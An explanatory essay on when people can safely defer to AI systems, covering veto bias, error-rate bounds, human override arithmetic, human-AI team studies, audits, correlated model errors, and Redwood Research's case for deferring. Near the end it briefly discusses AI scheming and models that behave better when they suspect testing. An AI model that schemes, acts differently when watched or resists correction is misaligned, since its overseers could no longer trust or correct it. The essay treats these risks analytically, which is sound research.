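This undermines the case for obeying vetoes on weak evidence. Suppose a company needs one of four contractors to repair a pressure vessel, and an AI system warns against three of them. The company loses almost nothing by obeying the first warning, because three other contractors can do the work. It loses a little more by obeying the second. Obeying the third leaves only one contractor, and if that contractor does bad work, the vessel may burst. Before hiring that contractor, the company needs as much evidence as it would if the AI had recommended the firm directly.

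The company could easily miss this if it judged each veto separately. A hidden bias towards one contractor could also affect the outcome more easily through vetoes than through a recommendation, because people ask for less evidence before obeying a veto. The bias need not be deliberate. A system trained mostly on records from one large firm might flag all the others as suspicious because something about them is unfamiliar.

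Companies can guard against this by keeping an option that the AI can't veto, such as postponing the repair with the vessel shut down. That helps only while postponing is safe and affordable. They can also limit how many options the AI may reject before a person has to review every option again, including the rejected ones. Finally, they can record which options remain after the vetoes. If the same contractor remains in nine reviews out of ten, someone should investigate that contractor and the vetoes against the others.

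## What follows when an AI's errors cannot be seen before acting?

A pharmacist who doubts an AI system's veto can settle the matter by phoning the doctor, but people must act on many other outputs before anyone can check them. Some mistakes will show up afterwards, but others never will. If a government signs a treaty on an AI's advice and the following years go badly, nobody can find out how they would have gone without the treaty.

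### Starting with small decisions

If errors show up afterwards, people can first defer on small decisions that are easy to undo, then give the system more authority as its record grows. Suppose a company lets an AI system place orders of up to £500 and learns within a month whether each one was a mistake. After 1,000 orders without a mistake, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate. Even if every mistake wasted the whole order, the average loss at that rate would be at most £1.50 per order.

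At the same error rate, the expected loss on a £5 million contract would be up to £15,000, which might be acceptable. But the results on small orders give the company little reason to expect the same rate on a large contract. A large contract has terms that no £500 order contains, and suppliers have far more to gain by misleading the system. An AI system with aims of its own might also behave well on small orders because it would gain little by misbehaving.

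The company could double the limit repeatedly, but going from £500 to £5 million would take 14 doublings. At each step, it would need 300 orders without a mistake to support an error rate below 1%. Few companies place 300 orders of £2 million, so it would probably have too few orders to support that error rate at the higher limits.

Some actions are too dangerous to include in a test. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives the examples of building a more capable AI system and urging a government to change course. Long projects are easier to test. If people plan to rely on a group of AI systems for ten months, they could first run a two-month trial and then extrapolate only fivefold in time. But the real project might involve hundreds of thousands of copies working at once, and few testers could afford a trial on that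 scale.

### Advice that nobody can mark

If errors never show, even a thousand pieces of strategic advice without a visible failure are no evidence that the advice was good.

Redwood Research points out that in philosophy and other conceptual work, people may be unable to reach a highly accurate answer however long they spend. Checking a project that would take people several years could itself take years, because the checker needs nearly as much background as the author.

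When no one can check an AI's answer before acting on it, testers can give the AI similar questions whose answers are known or soon will be. They could remove a field's recent research from the AI's training data, then see whether it makes the same discoveries. They could also ask it to continue unpublished research or forecast near-term events.

Redwood Research also suggests studying how an AI's behaviour changes with the quality of the feedback it received in training. Suppose markers who spend an hour on each answer rate 90% of a system's answers as good, but experts who spend a week on each rate only 60% as good. The system may have learned to convince hurried markers. If the gap stays small as the marking improves, testers have some reason to hope the answers would also pass checks too thorough to be practical.

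However, people want to defer on questions that nobody can mark, unlike these test questions. If the people rating strategic advice can't tell good advice from bad, training on their ratings rewards whatever sounds good to them. Redwood Research accepts that such an AI might only learn to approximate human judgment, mistakes included. Success on the test questions should raise people's confidence, but unlike with a record of orders, they can't calculate by how much.

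### Should someone who cannot check be able to override?

Companies often respond to uncertainty about an AI system by having a person make the final decision. Suppose the system is wrong 1% of the time, and the reviewer catches half of the errors but also rejects 2% of the correct outputs. In 100 decisions, the reviewer prevents 0.5 errors on average and rejects about two correct outputs. The review therefore does more good than harm only if a missed error is more than about four times as harmful as a needless rejection.

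Suppose an AI has error rate e, and a person catches a share c of its errors but also rejects a share r of its correct outputs. Letting the person override the AI reduces expected harm if a missed error is more than r(1 − e)/(ce) times as harmful as a needless rejection. The table keeps c at 50% and r at 2%.

| AI's error rate | Errors prevented in 10,000 decisions | Needless rejections | How many times worse a missed error must be |
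|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 180 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 50 | 198 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 200 | 400 |

As the AI improves, the person has fewer errors to catch but still rejects about as many correct outputs.

This person is fairly perceptive, since they are 25 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. Someone who couldn't tell the difference and rejected 2% of outputs at random would catch only 2% of the errors. Those rejections would break even only if a missed error were 99 times as harmful as a needless rejection. If it were more harmful than that, the person would do better to reject everything.

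Reviewers can improve these odds by overriding only for a specific reason, as Lange recommends, such as evidence the system probably did not have. Suppose a reviewer then catches 20% of the errors and rejects 0.2% of correct outputs. In 100 decisions, the reviewer prevents 0.2 errors and makes about 0.2 needless rejections, so overriding is worthwhile if a missed error is at least as bad as a needless rejection.

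If errors show up later, a company can measure how good its reviewers are, for example by asking them to record their objections on small decisions but follow the AI anyway. The reviewer in the first example would object about 25 times in 1,000 decisions and be right about five times. If errors never show up, nobody can measure c or r, so the company can't tell whether its reviewers are helping.

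### What happens when people have the last word?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

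One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. With the hotel reviews, people would have done better if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

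These findings might not apply to newer AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found a similar pattern across 420 later papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI by itself, so there is less evidence for the shortfall than for the gain.

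Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This makes sense if each does the part it is better at, though the comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the better results.

People may also catch fewer than half of an AI's errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If c falls as the AI improves, the table above makes overriding look better than it is at low error rates.

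These studies do not show that people should never have the last word, because an average score can give a trivial mistake the same weight as a fatal one. A reviewer who delays 20 harmless prescriptions and stops one lethal dose lowers the accuracy score but may save a life. The researchers also needed known answers or some other measure of performance, so the results are much weaker evidence about advice that nobody can score.

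### Checkable answers, audits, delay and limits

*Checkable answers* can sometimes help people find errors before acting that they would otherwise miss. A mathematician can ask for a proof in Lean. A manager who wants strategic advice can ask for separate claims, each with its source and assumptions, and for predictions that can be checked within a month. The manager may then find a false claim before acting. But the advice could still be bad even if every claim is true, because the AI may have left out a better option or an important risk. Much strategic and conceptual advice can't be broken into parts this way without losing the judgment that connects them.

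*Auditing a random sample* lets experts spend days on a few outputs instead of seconds on each. It can give a fair estimate of how often the system is wrong, if the experts can recognise an error when they look hard enough. It gives little protection against a rare disaster. If one output in 10,000 would be catastrophic and the experts examine 100, they have a 1% chance of examining it.

An auditor who checks only the cases where several AI systems are closely divided can miss most of their errors. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tested panels of seven AI judges. In the main experiment, the panel's majority was wrong 569 times. Only 199 of those errors came from votes of 4 to 3, and the other 65% came from votes with larger majorities. Extra evidence was most useful on the close votes, where it could change the result, but a sample meant to measure reliability must include unanimous votes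 too.

*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of AI work that people audited. AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Even if all 30 had been correct, the error rate could still have been as high as 10% by the 3/n rule. A second AI agent, from a different model family, reviewed more papers and largely agreed with the first, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the two could make similar errors.

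*Delay* helps only if the error will eventually become apparent or someone else will find it. It is especially useful when decisions are made much faster than their results appear. If an AI system makes 100 loans a week and bad loans take six months to show, the bank makes 2,600 loans before it learns how the first ones turned out. At ten loans a week, it would make only 260, but it would also lose nine-tenths of the business for those six months.

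*Limits on irreversible acts* reduce the harm from errors of every kind, including those that nobody notices. A company might let an AI system archive files but not delete them. Such limits can fail when small reversible steps add up. Suppose a system moves 5% of a company's orders to one supplier each month. The company could easily undo any single move, but after 20 months the other suppliers may have closed. Some decisions cannot be made reversible, such as releasing a model whose files anyone can copy.

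### Second opinions from other models

Asking several AI systems takes little time or money, but it helps much less if they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers.

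Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Second opinions from more accurate models may therefore be less independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether AI models on a panel tend to make the same errors. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

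A standard formula converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation. This panel's nine votes are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, so an operator who treated unanimous answers as nearly certain would have been wrong on about one in eleven of them.

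A majority vote also often did worse than the best model alone. The table includes two more of Kohli's tests and one from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

| Questions | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| A different set of sentence pairs | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
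| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On the legal questions, models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who didn't already know the answer had no way to tell which model was right.

Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product labels. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it did better than any single member. Errors were less correlated between model families than within them, so adding a new family helped more than rewording the instructions.

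People also need known answers to find out which model is best, so when errors never show, a panel may be the safer choice. On the first set of sentence pairs, the nine models were right about 67.5% of the time on average, so picking one at random would on average have done 4.5 points worse than the majority vote. Disagreement is useful in any case, because if two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong.

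A weaker model is a poor judge of a stronger one. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. It overrated weaker models when they made the same mistakes it did.

### The case for deferring anyway

All these remedies take time that people may not have. Suppose an overseer has to approve 10,000 outputs in an eight-hour day. That leaves less than three seconds for each, so in practice the AI is making the decisions, even if the company's rules assign them to the overseer. On this argument, people should compare deferring to the AI with the oversight they could really provide, including its mistakes, not with careful checks that nobody has time to make.

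Redwood Research expects this pressure to grow as AI systems become more capable. It expects organisations that insist on human decisions to fall behind, and it expects that people will eventually be unable to control the systems with safeguards alone. Its essay is mainly about letting AI do almost all the work of making later AI systems safe, including the strategic decisions. Redwood Research thinks this is probably the best strategy if people cannot gain more time, but it calls the risks huge and would much prefer more time.

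The argument depends on several conditions:

- The AI isn't *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate.
- Its behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour in use, and nobody has tampered with its training.
- It has good judgment and really tries to do well, even on work that nobody can check.
- It lets people correct it or shut it down, and it stays this way through the equivalent of years of work.

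Redwood Research would defer to systems only slightly more capable than they need to be, because such systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. It would also defer on some tasks first and leave others, such as strategy, to people for as long as necessary.

The AI wouldn't have to be perfect at the start if it could improve its successors. If each generation of AI halved the flaws it inherited, only about a thousandth of the original flaws would remain after ten generations. If each generation made the flaws 10% worse instead, they would grow to about 2.6 times their original size over the same ten generations. Redwood Research is fairly confident that a good enough AI could start a sequence of improvements, but it is unsure how good that AI would have to be. Redwood guesses that the chance of success might be above 90% given a good start and about a month's lead over outside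 dangers. That figure leaves out the chance that these conditions aren't met, so it isn't an estimate for the whole plan.

It is hard to show that the conditions hold. The essay mostly assumes that other work has dealt with scheming and misleading tests. But Apollo Research's experiments suggest that models can behave better when they suspect they are being tested, and auditors often fail to find faults that researchers have planted. Redwood Research doesn't claim that tests of behaviour would give high assurance even if those problems were solved. Its argument shows only why people might have to defer without good evidence for doing so.

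### The case for refusing

People could refuse to act on any AI output whose errors they can't see. For a large, irreversible decision, they would need to be nearly certain that the advice was right, and they can't be without a record or reasons they can follow. Refusing would also remove the incentive to build systems that are merely persuasive and give developers more reason to produce answers that people can check.

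One objection is that people already rely on human advice that nobody can check. A government that hires an expert on foreign policy rarely learns whether other advice would have worked better. Redwood Research makes a similar point about AI safety, where thoughtful researchers disagree strongly about what to do. If people refused to act on any judgment they could not check, they would also have to stop taking strategic advice from each other.

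But people have long experience of how human advisers go wrong, and different advisers make somewhat different mistakes. A single AI model may advise thousands of organisations at once, and competing models may share its errors. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, but anyone the models wrongly rejected would have had few other chances.

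People who refuse to defer to an AI with better judgment than their own avoid its mistakes but lose the benefit of its correct advice. Refusing can also be dangerous when the existing situation is dangerous, and a careful organisation may fall behind one that defers without precautions.

People can reduce these losses by treating uncheckable advice as a source of ideas. A minister could ask an AI for twenty possible policies and adopt one only after human advisers have worked out for themselves why it should succeed. The minister then benefits from the good ideas that the advisers can follow but misses the ones they can't, and will miss more as AI systems become more capable than the advisers.
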